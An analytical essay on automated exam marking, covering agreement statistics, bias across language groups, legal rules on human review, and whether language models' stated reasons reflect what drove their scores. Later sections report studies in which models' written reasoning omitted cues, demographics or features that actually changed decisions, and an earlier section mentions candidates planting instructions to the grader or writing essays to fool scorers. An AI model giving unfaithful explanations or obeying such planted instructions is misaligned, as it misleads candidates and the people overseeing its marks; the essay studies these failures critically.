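A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the machine does no better than giving everyone the average mark. On one test question, the machine had a kappa of 0.86 and a standardised mean difference of 0.01, both well within the limits, but a PRMSE of 0.25. Using PRMSE requires more than one person to mark at least a sample of the responses, and the field had no accepted threshold for it.

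### What kappa measures and what it hides

Suppose a person and a machine each mark the same 100 essays from 1 to 3, with these results.

| | Machine gives 1 | Machine gives 2 | Machine gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gives 1 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Human gives 2 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Human gives 3 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 80 essays and differ by one point on the other 20. Quadratic weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of the gap divided by the square of the largest possible gap. The largest possible gap here is 2, so the penalty is 1/4 for a one-point gap and 1 for a two-point gap. The total observed penalty is 20 × 1/4 = 5.

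The next step is to work out the penalty if the two sets of marks had nothing to do with each other. Each cell would then hold its row total times its column total, divided by 100. That puts 12.5 essays in each of the four cells with a one-point gap and 6.25 in each of the two corners with a two-point gap, so the chance penalty is 50 × 1/4 + 12.5 × 1 = 25. Then

kappa = 1 − 5/25 = 0.80

This clears the 0.70 threshold. The averages are identical as well, so the standardised mean difference is zero.

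The machine marked ten essays lower than the human did and ten higher. If 20 of the candidates are second-language writers and all ten of the lower marks went to them, half of that group lost a point, and the group's average is 0.5 below its average from the human. The standard deviation of the human marks is about 0.71, so the standardised mean difference for the group is −0.71. The figures in the table do not change, and kappa is still 0.80.

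If the pass mark is 2, five second-language writers fail who would have passed under the human grader, and five other candidates pass who would have failed. The overall pass rate stays at 75%, so the board cannot detect the problem from that figure either.

The remedy is to calculate the figures for each group separately, as WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans* insists, with 0.10 as an example of a limit for the standardised mean difference. This takes a fair number of essays. In the example, the gap between the two marks has a standard deviation of about 0.45, and a standardised difference of 0.10 is 0.07 of a mark. To estimate a group's difference to within 0.10 either way, with 95% confidence, the board needs about

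(1.96 × 0.447 / 0.0707)² ≈ 154

essays from that group with both human and machine marks. A national exam has plenty of second-language writers, but it may not have 154 deaf candidates in one subject in one summer. The board could combine several years, if the scorer stayed the same. Otherwise it cannot prove much about the smallest groups, some of whom probably write in ways the scorer has seldom met.

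### The limit that human error sets

Human marks are an imperfect reference. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) treats each mark as a true score plus random error and calculates how high kappa could be.

A perfect machine would reach a kappa of about √ρ₂ against the average of two examiners' marks, where ρ₂ is the share of variation in that average that reflects true scores. A machine as error-prone as one examiner would reach about √(ρ₁ × ρ₂), where ρ₁ is the same share for one examiner's marks.

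If the reliability of one examiner's scores (ρ₁) is 0.60, error makes up the other 0.40 of the variance. Averaging two examiners halves the error to 0.20, so the reliability of the average is ρ₂ = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. A perfect machine would correlate with that average at √0.75 = 0.87, and one as good as a single examiner would correlate at √0.45 = 0.67, but the two examiners correlate with each other at 0.60. A vendor whose scorer reaches 0.64 could therefore truthfully advertise that it beats the agreement between humans, although the scorer is slightly worse than a single human.

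Uto checked the theory with simulated marks from 0 to 10. When the examiners' errors had a standard deviation of 2, kappa between two examiners was 0.68, the target for a machine as good as one examiner was 0.75, and the ceiling was 0.90. Agreement between examiners becomes a more misleading standard as their marking gets noisier.

The method assumes that examiners' errors are random. If most examiners mark second-language writers down for content, the prejudice is part of the "true" score, because that score is the average of what examiners would give. A machine that copied the prejudice would come closer to the ceiling. To detect this prejudice, the board needs evidence that doesn't come from the same kind of examiner, such as how those candidates do in later courses.

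### How accurate recent models are

Older figures are mostly of historical interest. GPT-3 reached a kappa of 0.39 on 12,100 TOEFL essays in 2023, and ChatGPT 3.5 reached a weighted kappa of 0.41 on master's-level exam answers. Journals also publish slowly. *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* appeared in June 2026, but the newest of the ten models it compares is from early 2025.

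AlGhamdi tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a real midterm exam in computer graphics at a Saudi university. The students wrote by hand in a mixture of Arabic and English. The system graded 60 papers in about 45 minutes, and AlGhamdi, who teaches the course, marked 20 of them independently. The two sets of totals correlated at 0.97. They differed by an average of 0.85 of a mark out of 20, and the system's totals were higher by 0.68 on average. A correlation can be high despite such a bias, because adding the same amount to every mark leaves it unchanged. The system also graded another 15 papers twice, a week apart, with a consistency of 0.96.

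These results are impressive, but the study was small and had only one human marker. The machine did worse on drawings, and in several papers it gave marks for keywords without checking for understanding. AlGhamdi thinks it can help with objective and short answers but should not replace the instructor in borderline cases. AlGhamdi also reviews another 2026 study, by Perš and colleagues, which used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to grade handwritten engineering quizzes with circuit diagrams. The grades differed from the lecturer's by about 8 points out of 100.

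*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) is probably the largest test of whether models and human raters are interchangeable on longer typed answers. It used 631 German responses from economics and medicine students, each rated by two to five people. The researchers tried 15 open-weight models with hundreds of prompt configurations. For 91 of 103 criteria, the best one could replace a human rater without lowering agreement in the group.

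Most of those criteria were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the student named the most likely diagnosis, and these are easier to agree on than a level for content. A board that chose the best of several hundred configurations would also have to confirm its choice on new answers, since some configurations will do well by luck. Baumartz and colleagues say that validation against human ratings remains necessary.

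A good rubric may matter more than the choice of model. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that, when models graded exam answers with a detailed rubric, the choice of model accounted for 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and differed more between models. Exam boards may therefore be able to use cheaper models, although models that agree can still make the same mistake.

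### Differences between groups

Far fewer studies break their results down by group. AlGhamdi's 20 papers are too few to divide, and the computer science study collected no demographic data. The most detailed recent results are in Gayed's *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026). Gayed fine-tuned Google's open model Gemma 3 on 480 essays, then had it score 12,100 others from the TOEFL. Speakers of each of 11 languages wrote 1,100 of these, and human raters had placed every essay in a low, medium or high band.

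Overall kappa was 0.702, just above the usual threshold, and the model placed only two essays two bands away from the human rating. Within each band, though, writers with European first languages scored higher than writers with East Asian ones, by 0.21 points in the low band, 0.33 in the medium and 0.30 in the high, on a scale that goes up to 5. The model agreed with human raters on 85.6% of the essays by German speakers that the raters had placed in the high band, but on only 51.6% of those by Japanese speakers.

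On low-band essays, the gap made the model more accurate for East Asian writers, because it moved only 34% of their essays up to medium, compared with 51% of the European writers' essays. Average accuracy across all bands would therefore hide most of the problem, since the model matched the human band for 79.1% of the Japanese speakers' essays and 76.5% of the German speakers'.

The mix of languages in the training data doesn't explain the gap. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost equal numbers of the training essays, 56 and 52, but the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Gayed leaves two explanations open. European writers may have written better essays within each band, since a band covers a wide range of scores, or the model may respond to habits of organisation and phrasing that have little to do with what the test measures.

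The public data contain only the bands, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. Someone with the original human scores could get much closer to an answer by comparing essays with exactly the same score. The view that proof matters more than explanation depends on that kind of access. If a provider keeps its data private, candidates have to take the proof on trust.

Older engines are no safer. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) compared a traditional scoring model with language models and found that both differed from human scorers when grading pupils who were still learning English. The traditional model had larger gaps overall, while the language models' disparities were subtler. A board that switched to a feature-based engine because it is easier to interpret could end up with less fair scores, though it would have a better chance of finding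 out why.

### Essays written to fool the scorer

The main technical objection to this view is that a machine can agree with examiners for the wrong reasons. Candidates who know more usually write more, so a scorer that counts words will agree with examiners quite well. Testing it on ordinary essays won't easily reveal the problem, because the longer ones are usually better. Someone has to write test essays that are long but poor, or short but good.

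In 2001, ETS researchers led by Donald Powers told writing experts how e-rater worked and invited them to write essays that would earn higher or lower scores than they deserved. Two trained readers then scored the same essays. The experts were more successful at getting scores that were too high than too low, and one did it by repeating a few paragraphs dozens of times. Perelman's program for generating meaningless essays later exploited similar weaknesses.

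An essay-scoring engine can agree very closely with human graders on ordinary candidates' essays and still have a serious flaw that any well-coached candidate can exploit. Once enough candidates exploit it, the measured agreement is no longer accurate, because it comes from essays by people who weren't trying to fool the engine.

Defenders of the proof view reply that the same criticism applies to human markers. In 2005 Perelman found that length alone predicted most of the scores in a set of human-scored sample essays from the SAT, the American college admissions test. No one concluded that examiners should publish how much weight they give each feature of an essay. Defenders argue that the sensible response in both cases is to test for the fault and correct it.

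Such tests are easy to run on a machine. The board can take 500 real essays, add 80 words of padding to each, shuffle the paragraphs, or replace the facts with false ones, and see whether the content ratings change as they should. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests fairness in a similar way, by checking whether writing style alone changes the grade in mathematics, programming and essay tasks. These tests are much harder to run on human examiners, who get tired and may recognise an essay they have already read.

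Independent measures of writing ability also help to test validity. In 2010 Sara Weigle compared TOEFL essay scores with students' self-assessments, their instructors' ratings and samples of their other writing. E-rater's scores and human raters' scores both correlated moderately with these measures. If e-rater had been counting only irrelevant features, its scores should have had clearly weaker correlations than the human ones.

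The reply is reasonable but limited, because the board can only test for tricks it has thought of. Language models are probably harder to fool with nonsense than e-rater was, but AlGhamdi's grader still gave credit for keywords, and a candidate can now try putting an instruction to the grader in the essay. If the board could read the engine, it would see that length counts toward the score before any candidate took advantage of it. Otherwise, it has to keep attacking its own scorer, preferably with outsiders who are paid to succeed, and repeat the attacks on every new version.

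## The view that a human must make the judgement

Even if an automated scorer passed every such test, no person would have read the failed candidate's essay and judged that it deserved a 3. People who hold this view think this wrongs her, even if the 3 is accurate. They argue that a mark can close off a career, so someone has to answer for it. That person must give reasons when she challenges the mark, change it if she is right, and face consequences if the marking was careless.

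An exam board can answer for its scoring software as a carmaker answers for its brakes, by defending its choice of scorer and the tests it ran. But it can't defend the judgement that a particular paragraph fell short of level 4 unless someone at the board has read that paragraph and formed a view.

### What an examiner can answer for

*The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking* (Morley and Walland, 2025) makes the fullest case for human examiners. Morley and Walland both work at Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which runs exams. They imagine an overseer who finds that an automated marker has given wrong marks to scripts whose marks had already been agreed, but cannot find out why. If an examiner had made the mistake, her team leader would ask her about it. Her annotations would show where the script met the criteria, and she is accountable through a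 chain that runs up to the public regulator. Many examiners also teach, which may make them more anxious to get a student's result right.

Morley and Walland's argument is weakest where it says the team leader can rely on an honest examiner's answer, because Zerilli and colleagues reviewed evidence that people sincerely give reasons that played no part in their decisions. Part of the argument still holds. If the examiner says the essay has no counter-argument and her team leader points to one, she has to reconsider the mark, even if that wasn't her real reason for giving it.

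Williamson adds points about exams as an institution. Students in England expect experts to judge their best work at 16 and 18, and changes to this during the pandemic, including the use of algorithms, provoked strong reactions. Marking a history essay also draws on the values of the discipline, which change, and a scorer trained on marks from 2026 would still mark by the values of 2026 in 2030. Teachers who examine each summer also take what they learn back to their classrooms. If software did the marking, schools would lose that expertise, and the board would have fewer people who could tell when the software was wrong.

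These are good reasons to keep many people marking. They don't show that a person must mark every script.

### Ofqual's rule on sole marking

In September 2023, Ofqual wrote to all the awarding organisations it regulates to tell them that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Its first reason was that the rules require a human judgement in marking decisions. Its second was that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make AI marks unfair. On the second point it applied a precautionary principle, so it did not need proof that a particular system was unfair.

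The first reason is the definition of an assessor, which Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* quotes as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". The awarding body bans AI as the sole marker for all its qualifications, including those that schools and colleges mark themselves. City & Guilds, another awarding body, takes the same position in *Using AI with confidence*, which makes assessors fully accountable for their marks even when they use AI tools.

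Better evidence could one day resolve the concern about bias and inaccuracy, but it would not make software a person, so Ofqual would also have to change the definition to allow AI as a sole marker. Ofqual has left room to do so, since its 2024 policy asked for more evidence before it could be assured that sole marking by AI was appropriate. The rule does not cover all marking software, because Ofqual does not count a program as AI if human experts have set its marking rules and it cannot adapt beyond them.

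Ofqual updated the policy on 16 July 2026, with more emphasis on innovation and growth, but the ban appears to stand. *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, from BATOD (the association for teachers of deaf children), quotes Ofqual's statement that "our regulatory approach remains the same".

Ofqual wants exam boards to use AI to support human marking. Williamson welcomes its use for checking the quality of human marking and for helping to train markers, both of which leave a person to decide the candidate's mark.

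Williamson's 2026 paper leaves the harder cases open. Williamson asks whether it counts as human review when a system marks every script while statisticians watch the averages and investigate anything odd, but does not settle the question. Williamson also does not specify how much checking is enough when people look at only some of the marks. If a board let software mark some assessment objectives and examiners the others, it would have to make sure that a candidate didn't get credit twice for the same point. Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for AI-generated marks in high-stakes exams under the right conditions, but finds that current evidence does not support a general case for them.

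The e-Assessment Association uses the same facts about exam boards as the defenders of human marking, but to argue that AI can be part of the marking process if humans oversee it. Exams have never relied on one person's judgement, it argues, which is why boards use double marking, moderation and statistical monitoring, and AI can be added to these. The argument is persuasive for using AI to check examiners, but less so for using it as the first marker, because moderators of human marking check a judgement that a person has already made.

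### Academic judgement in universities

Ofqual does not regulate degrees, so a university that wants software to mark essays faces no such ban. But Jim Dickinson argues in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that AI marking could weaken the legal protection universities rely on when students dispute their marks.

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator handles student complaints in England and Wales, but the Higher Education Act 2004 bars it from considering any part of a complaint that concerns academic judgement. The adjudicator defines this as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential, and a decision doesn't qualify merely because an academic made it. Courts have also been unwilling to decide what mark a student deserved.

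Dickinson's argument follows from that definition. The law stops a student from disputing an expert's view of her essay because an expert has looked at it and formed that view. Whether an expert did so is a question of fact, which the adjudicator can investigate, so the student can ask who or what decided her mark.

How a marker reached a mark may matter when a student complains. An MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the adjudicator reasonably gave more weight to the marker's account of the marking than to the result of an AI detection tool. A marker who had started from a model's suggested mark would have to give a different account.

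Nobody seems to have tested the argument in a complaint where the university admits to AI marking. The argument is strongest where the model's mark stands unless an academic changes it, and weak where the academic marks the work before seeing the model's mark. If the university lost the protection, it would probably have to get an academic to mark the work properly, but the loss would not in itself raise the student's mark.

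### What the law accepts as human involvement

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests.

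Article 14 sets out what a person must be able to do, but it does not require anyone to read an essay before the mark counts. For remote biometric identification, the same article generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. The legislators could have written a similar rule for exams or hiring, but did not.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's test requires the reviewer to understand the output, be able to overrule it, and have actually analysed it alongside the other evidence. A reviewer who can see and change the software's score of 3 but has no time to open the essay would fail this test, though she could satisfy much of Article 14.

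| | What a person must do | When | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofqual's rule | Mark the work or review the marking | Before the result | The board breaks its conditions |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | While the system is in use, from 2 December 2027 | The system or its use breaks the Act |
| California | Interpret the output, analyse it with other information, have authority to change the decision | Before the decision | The rules on automated decisions apply |
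| Colorado | Reconsider the decision without defaulting to the output | After a bad result, on request, where commercially reasonable | The attorney general can act |

In California, a business that passes the test for human involvement is exempt from the rules on automated decisions, including the duties to notify people and explain the logic. The exemption gives the business a reason to provide real human involvement, but an equally strong reason to claim it whether or not it is real.

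### California's exemption for admissions and hiring

A California business that falls under the rules can still avoid offering an opt-out or a human appeal in admissions and hiring if it meets two conditions, which Zweifel-Keegan also describes. The business must use the tool solely to assess how well the person would perform, and the tool must work for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

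"Solely" may be the strictest of these words. A test of coding skill satisfies it, but a score arguably does not if it combines coding skill with a prediction of how long the applicant would stay or how low a salary she would accept, because neither is an ability to do the job.

California requires that the tool work but sets no numerical standard for this. An employer could cite a validation study, and an applicant who doubted it would have trouble getting the data. The employer must still give notice before using the tool, including what part a human plays, and answer requests for information about the decision. But for the decisions that matter most to applicants and students, California accepts proof that the tool is valid and fair in place of human involvement, and the business initially judges that proof itself.

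### The dispute over "meaningful human review" in Colorado

The Colorado Department of Law (2026) published draft rules on 11 August for the law that takes effect in January. Under the draft, a person who receives an adverse decision could use a clearly labelled link in the notice to request "meaningful human review" to the extent commercially reasonable. The department said it wanted to clarify when a review is meaningful and how to decide whether it is commercially reasonable. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, read the draft as strengthening the reviewer's independence and authority to override.

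The draft would also make reviews easier to use. The statute already lets people ask for the personal data used in the decision. The draft specifies that this data includes the final score or rank and every input about the person, and its sample notices state the principal reasons for each decision. An applicant could use this information to tell the reviewer what to check.

In one of the draft's examples, a tool does not recommend a software developer for promotion. Two people review the recommendation, but the employer still owes her the notice. In Colorado, then, involving people in the process does not by itself remove the duties.

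Business groups object to how far this goes. An interim draft of 6 October presumes that a tool materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, was reviewed by the decision-maker and was consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation, argues that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who reaches the tool's conclusion on independent grounds would trigger the presumption, so a business would have less reason to employ one. The Chamber's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* had asked for objective signs of meaningful involvement, such as authority to consider additional factors and to approve, modify or reject a recommendation.

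Crenshaw also says that the interim rule on human review is more prescriptive than the statute, which Crenshaw describes as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override. This description omits the statute's requirements that the reviewer consider the primary evidence and not default to the output.

Consumer groups think the drafts are too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation that filed comments with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called the proposed rules a positive step. But its counsel, Kara Williams, told the public hearing on 26 October that many of them would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Their complaint is about the rules in general, but in the provision on human review, the words "commercially reasonable" seem to give deployers the easiest way to do so.

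The business side is right that agreement doesn't prove influence, since two examiners who both give a 3 have not necessarily copied each other. But the employer can rebut the presumption, and under the interim draft, independent review of substantial information is grounds for doing so. It makes sense to put this burden on the employer, because only the employer knows how its reviewers worked. It will need evidence from the time of the decision and may not have long to set up a way of keeping it. The federation expects final rules only shortly before 1 January and has asked for at least twelve months after publication to comply.

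### The person who approves everything

Critics of this view say that the machine still makes the decision when a human approves every output. If a reviewer confirms the marks on 60 essays an hour, and each essay takes ten minutes to read, she cannot have read most of them. Her name is on the marks, but they are the same as they would have been without her.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that a reviewer is approving marks without checking them. If the system is right about 97 essays in 100, a careful reviewer will also approve about 97. The board can test whether reviewers are checking by including essays with deliberately wrong marks, much as it already uses essays with agreed marks to check its examiners. Reviewers may let some of the wrong marks through. Wonkhe cites an experiment in which teachers were less likely to correct an unduly harsh mark if they thought it came from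 an AI.

The signature holds the wrong person responsible, which weakens the defence that it at least holds someone responsible. The reviewer had a minute per essay and little control over the result, whereas the manager who set her quota had decided in advance that nobody would judge the essays. Someone who wants accountability should ask that manager for reasons.

The objection therefore defeats the version of this view that only requires a human to sign off on the machine's mark, but it does not apply when an examiner reads the essay and commits to a mark before seeing the machine's.

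### What real review costs

The problem with that process is the amount of labour it requires. If a board has 60,000 essays and each takes ten minutes to mark, marking them all takes 10,000 hours. These are the hours different arrangements would require, ignoring the cost of the software.

| Arrangement | Human hours | Essays a person has properly read |
|---|---|---|
| One examiner marks everything | 10,000 | 60,000 |
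| AI marks, a person re-reads everything | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| AI marks, a person spends one minute approving each | 1,000 | Few or none |
| AI marks, a person properly reads a 10% sample | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Two examiners mark everything | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| One examiner and AI mark separately, second examiner reads 10% | 11,000 | 60,000 |

Williamson found that full review saves nothing. Wonkhe adds that savings appear only if the academic doesn't redo the thinking, in which case the mark is no longer the academic's judgement. This is correct for a board that now pays one examiner per essay, and any AI it adds is an extra expense that only better marking can justify.

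A board that pays two examiners per essay could replace one with AI and still give every candidate a human reader. This would save 9,000 of the 20,000 hours in this example. The approval and sampling arrangements take the same number of hours, but sampling is the better use of that time, because 6,000 careful readings can reveal a faulty scorer and 60,000 glances probably won't. However, sampling would leave 54,000 candidates with no human judgement of their work.

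A board could instead spend its reading hours on essays where a different mark would change the result. If 3,000 candidates fall just below the pass mark, reading all their essays takes 500 hours. The candidate with 3.5 might well be among them. A candidate whose good but unusual essay the system rated at 1 would not be, even though she would most need a human reader.

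## Whether a language model's stated reasons explain its score

A language model that rates an essay can also write reasons for the rating, in seconds and for every candidate. For an exam board, this would be by far the cheapest way to give an explanation to the candidate who failed by half a point. But the reasons explain her result only if they report what produced her essay's rating of 3.

### Plausible, correct and faithful

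Suppose the model adds this comment to the 3 for content: "The essay shows sound knowledge but deals only briefly with the opposing view, which keeps it below level 4."

A language model might rate a student's essay 3 and comment that its treatment of the opposing view is too brief for level 4. The comment is plausible if a reader finds it a sensible reason for the mark. It matches the rubric if it applies the right criterion and describes the essay correctly. It is faithful only if the brief treatment of the opposing view kept the rating at 3. If the mark scheme asks for a developed opposing view at level 4 and the student's paragraph on it is short, an examiner who compared the comment with the essay would approve it, even if something else kept the rating at 3.

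The board now scores edited versions of the essay, as it would when looking for a counterfactual explanation. The results are invented.

| Version of the essay | Content rating |
|---|---|
| Original | 3 |
| Opposing view fully developed, grammar unchanged | 3 |
| Grammar corrected, opposing view unchanged | 4 |

Her grammar kept the rating at 3, but the comment didn't mention grammar. Grammar already counts towards her language rating, so the scorer penalised it twice, and without the second penalty she would have passed. She can't see this fault from the comment, which leads her to practise counter-arguments.

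*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. It can be incomplete, omitting something that influenced the answer, or unsound, citing something that didn't. The comment on her essay is both incomplete and unsound. To find omissions, a tester changes a feature the explanation doesn't mention and checks whether the score changes. To find unsound reasons, the tester removes or repairs the feature the explanation cites and checks whether the score stays the same.

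Both tests are easy to get wrong. A fuller opposing view also makes the essay longer, so the tester should try adding an irrelevant passage of the same length. Whole-number ratings can hide a real effect, such as a rise from 2.8 to 3.3. And if either of two faults is enough to hold an essay at 3, repairing one changes nothing, although both are genuine reasons. (That isn't what happened here, because correcting the grammar was enough to raise the rating.)

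The order in which a model writes its score and its reasons also matters. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) describes an essay scorer trained to give the score first and the justification afterwards. The justification may be accurate, but it can't have produced the score because the model wrote it later. If a model writes its reasons first, they can influence the score and still leave out something that affected it.

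### Hidden cues in test questions

In the best-known early test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted cues in multiple-choice questions, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the right answer was always A. They asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to reason step by step. On a set of 13 tasks, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points as the models followed the cues. The written reasoning hardly ever mentioned a cue and instead gave other grounds for the wrong answer.

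Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They added hints to the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews both experiments and extends the question to language models that judge other systems' summaries.

Those models are now old, and exam candidates don't usually plant hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a model's explanations help to predict what it will do when the question changes, so they are unlikely to be pure invention. But explanations can be informative on average and still mislead the person who receives one. In the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason, without mentioning race or marital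 status. When the researchers changed the person from white and never married to Black and divorced, but kept the occupation the same, the prediction reversed.

### Résumé screeners

Studies of hiring provide more direct evidence, because researchers can change the name on a résumé without changing the qualifications. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with real résumés and several commercial and open models. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate removed nearly all the bias. When the tests included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

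Karvonen and Marks searched the models' stated reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped when only the demographic signal changed, and none of the reasoning acknowledged the change. In four open models, they also neutralised the internal signals associated with race and gender. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, which is good evidence that those signals were driving the decisions.

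*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for unknown biases, unlike Karvonen and Marks, who knew which ones to look for. One language model reads a few applications and proposes features that might affect the decision. The system then writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without, and asks the model under test to decide on both. It counts the pairs in which the decision flips each way. It classifies a feature as an unstated influence if significantly more decisions flip in one direction than the other and the model cites the feature in no more than 30% of the flipped cases.

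The researchers ran this on seven models, mostly from 2025, with 1,336 hiring cases, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Most effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. Gender and ethnicity effects appeared in all three tasks, again in favour of women and minorities. Some models also favoured loan applicants who wrote formally. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, the model treated the ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other.

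A reviewer who saw only one of those two letters would find nothing wrong with it, because the cited ratio is real and lenders do care about it. The reviewer would have to compare the two letters to see that the ratio didn't decide the case.

These effects are small enough that most applicants would have received the same decision either way, and the study has weaknesses. Models wrote the altered applications and may have changed more than they should have. The model that checked whether the reasoning cited a feature agreed with human judges 84% of the time. Models also differ in how much they disclose. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, sometimes adding that it was irrelevant, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. Training a model to reason doesn't seem to increase disclosure much, since QwQ-32B left out about as much as a similar model without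 that training.

An employer could apply the same method to a rejection letter. If the stated reason is a lack of management experience, the employer can add some to the résumé and score it again. Rastogi (2026) tried this with small open models in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, though the "candidates" were possible answers to quiz questions. When a model's stated reason for rejecting an option was that its profile lacked some fact, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it. In one set of three models, this moved the choice towards the rejected option more than an irrelevant sentence did, but a second set showed no clear effect. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

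Newer audits don't necessarily test whether the stated reasons caused the score. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems published in November, checks whether the stated reasons are consistent with the résumé, and states that this doesn't establish what happened inside the model. Checks of this kind catch invented qualifications, but they would have passed both loan letters.

### Essay graders

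Research on essay rationales has often compared the reasons written by models with those written by people, as Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) did in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*. A close match would show that a model writes like an examiner, but a model could do that whatever had determined its score. Williamson cites a warning from Naismith and colleagues that GPT-4's rationales may rationalise ratings that actually rest on biasing features. Yet a list of recommended validity evidence that Williamson adapts from Casabianca and colleagues includes checking the model's reasoning against the definition of the construct, which tests only whether the reasoning matches the rubric.

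Even the rubric may have less influence than its prominence in the prompt suggests. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used 493 pairs of generated responses, one that met a criterion and one that broke it, and had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judge each. The verdict changed as it should have in 37.7% of pairs, stayed the same in 44.4% and changed the wrong way in 17.8%. The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger and should do better, but if this judge had cited the criterion to explain its verdicts, the explanation would often have been unsound.

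Other studies change or measure features that a rationale would rarely mention, such as length. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) found that the scores of 18 models followed essay length less closely than human scores did, with a median correlation of 0.42 against 0.73. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) padded responses with meaningless text and found that this did not inflate the scores given by one scorer built on a language model. However, a University of Cambridge (2026) study of psychology essays from three UK universities found that AI markers were oversensitive to length, vocabulary range and sentence complexity.

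These findings may be compatible, because each study compares models with human markers, and lecturers who mark degree essays may reward length less than the raters in the 18-model study did. The disagreement is reason enough for a board to test whether its own scorer rewards length on its own essays. The board won't learn this from the rationales, since a model is unlikely to write that an essay earned a 4 by reaching 478 words.

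### SHAP, LIME and saliency maps

A board can use a separate method to estimate what influenced the score, instead of asking the model for its reasons. Three kinds of method are common.

SHAP divides the credit for a score among the parts of the essay. It adds the parts one at a time in every possible order, records how much the score rises with each addition, and averages the rises for each part. Suppose an essay would score 2 without a claim and its supporting evidence, 3 with the claim alone, 2 with the evidence alone and 4 with both. The evidence adds 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, so its share is 0.5. The claim adds 1 or 2, so its share is 1.5. The shares add up to the full rise of 2, but they don't show the candidate that her evidence added nothing without the claim. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck (2026), in *XAI as Compliance and Design Strategy for Automated Grading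 Systems*, point out that SHAP assumes features are independent, which argument and evidence are not. The method also relies on scores for essays that nobody would write, such as one with evidence for a missing claim.

LIME explains a single score by making many altered copies of the essay, usually with random words missing, and scoring them all. It then fits a simple formula that predicts those scores from the words that remain, and the formula's weights serve as the explanation. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck note that the explanation can change from one run to the next because the copies are random. A candidate who appealed could receive two different lists of influential words for the same essay and score. Essays with missing words are also unlike those the scorer normally processes, so the scores they receive may reveal little about how it scores complete essays.

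A saliency map colours each word by how much the score changes when the model's internal representation of that word changes slightly. Making one usually requires access to the model's internals, which a board that rents a commercial model doesn't have. The map shows where the score is sensitive but not why. If "however" is highlighted, the model may have recognised a counter-argument, or it may have learned that good essays contain the word. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck say that people tend to overestimate how well they understand a system after seeing a coherent explanation of it. According to Williamson, Lottridge and colleagues judged in 2024 that saliency values could not yet explain AI marks satisfactorily.

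These methods are more useful to developers, who can look for patterns across thousands of essays. *Validating LLM-Based Essay Scorers* (2026) uses SHAP to argue that a scorer in medical education responds mainly to content and reasoning. But language models produce some of the scorer's features, and SHAP doesn't show how they do so.

*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP with language models' own selections of the sentences that most influenced a score. The models rated teachers' feedback to pupils from 1 to 7, using transcripts of primary mathematics lessons. SHAP picked the ten most influential sentences for BERT-type scorers, while prompted language models listed their own ten. The researchers then deleted the sentences one by one and rescored the transcript.

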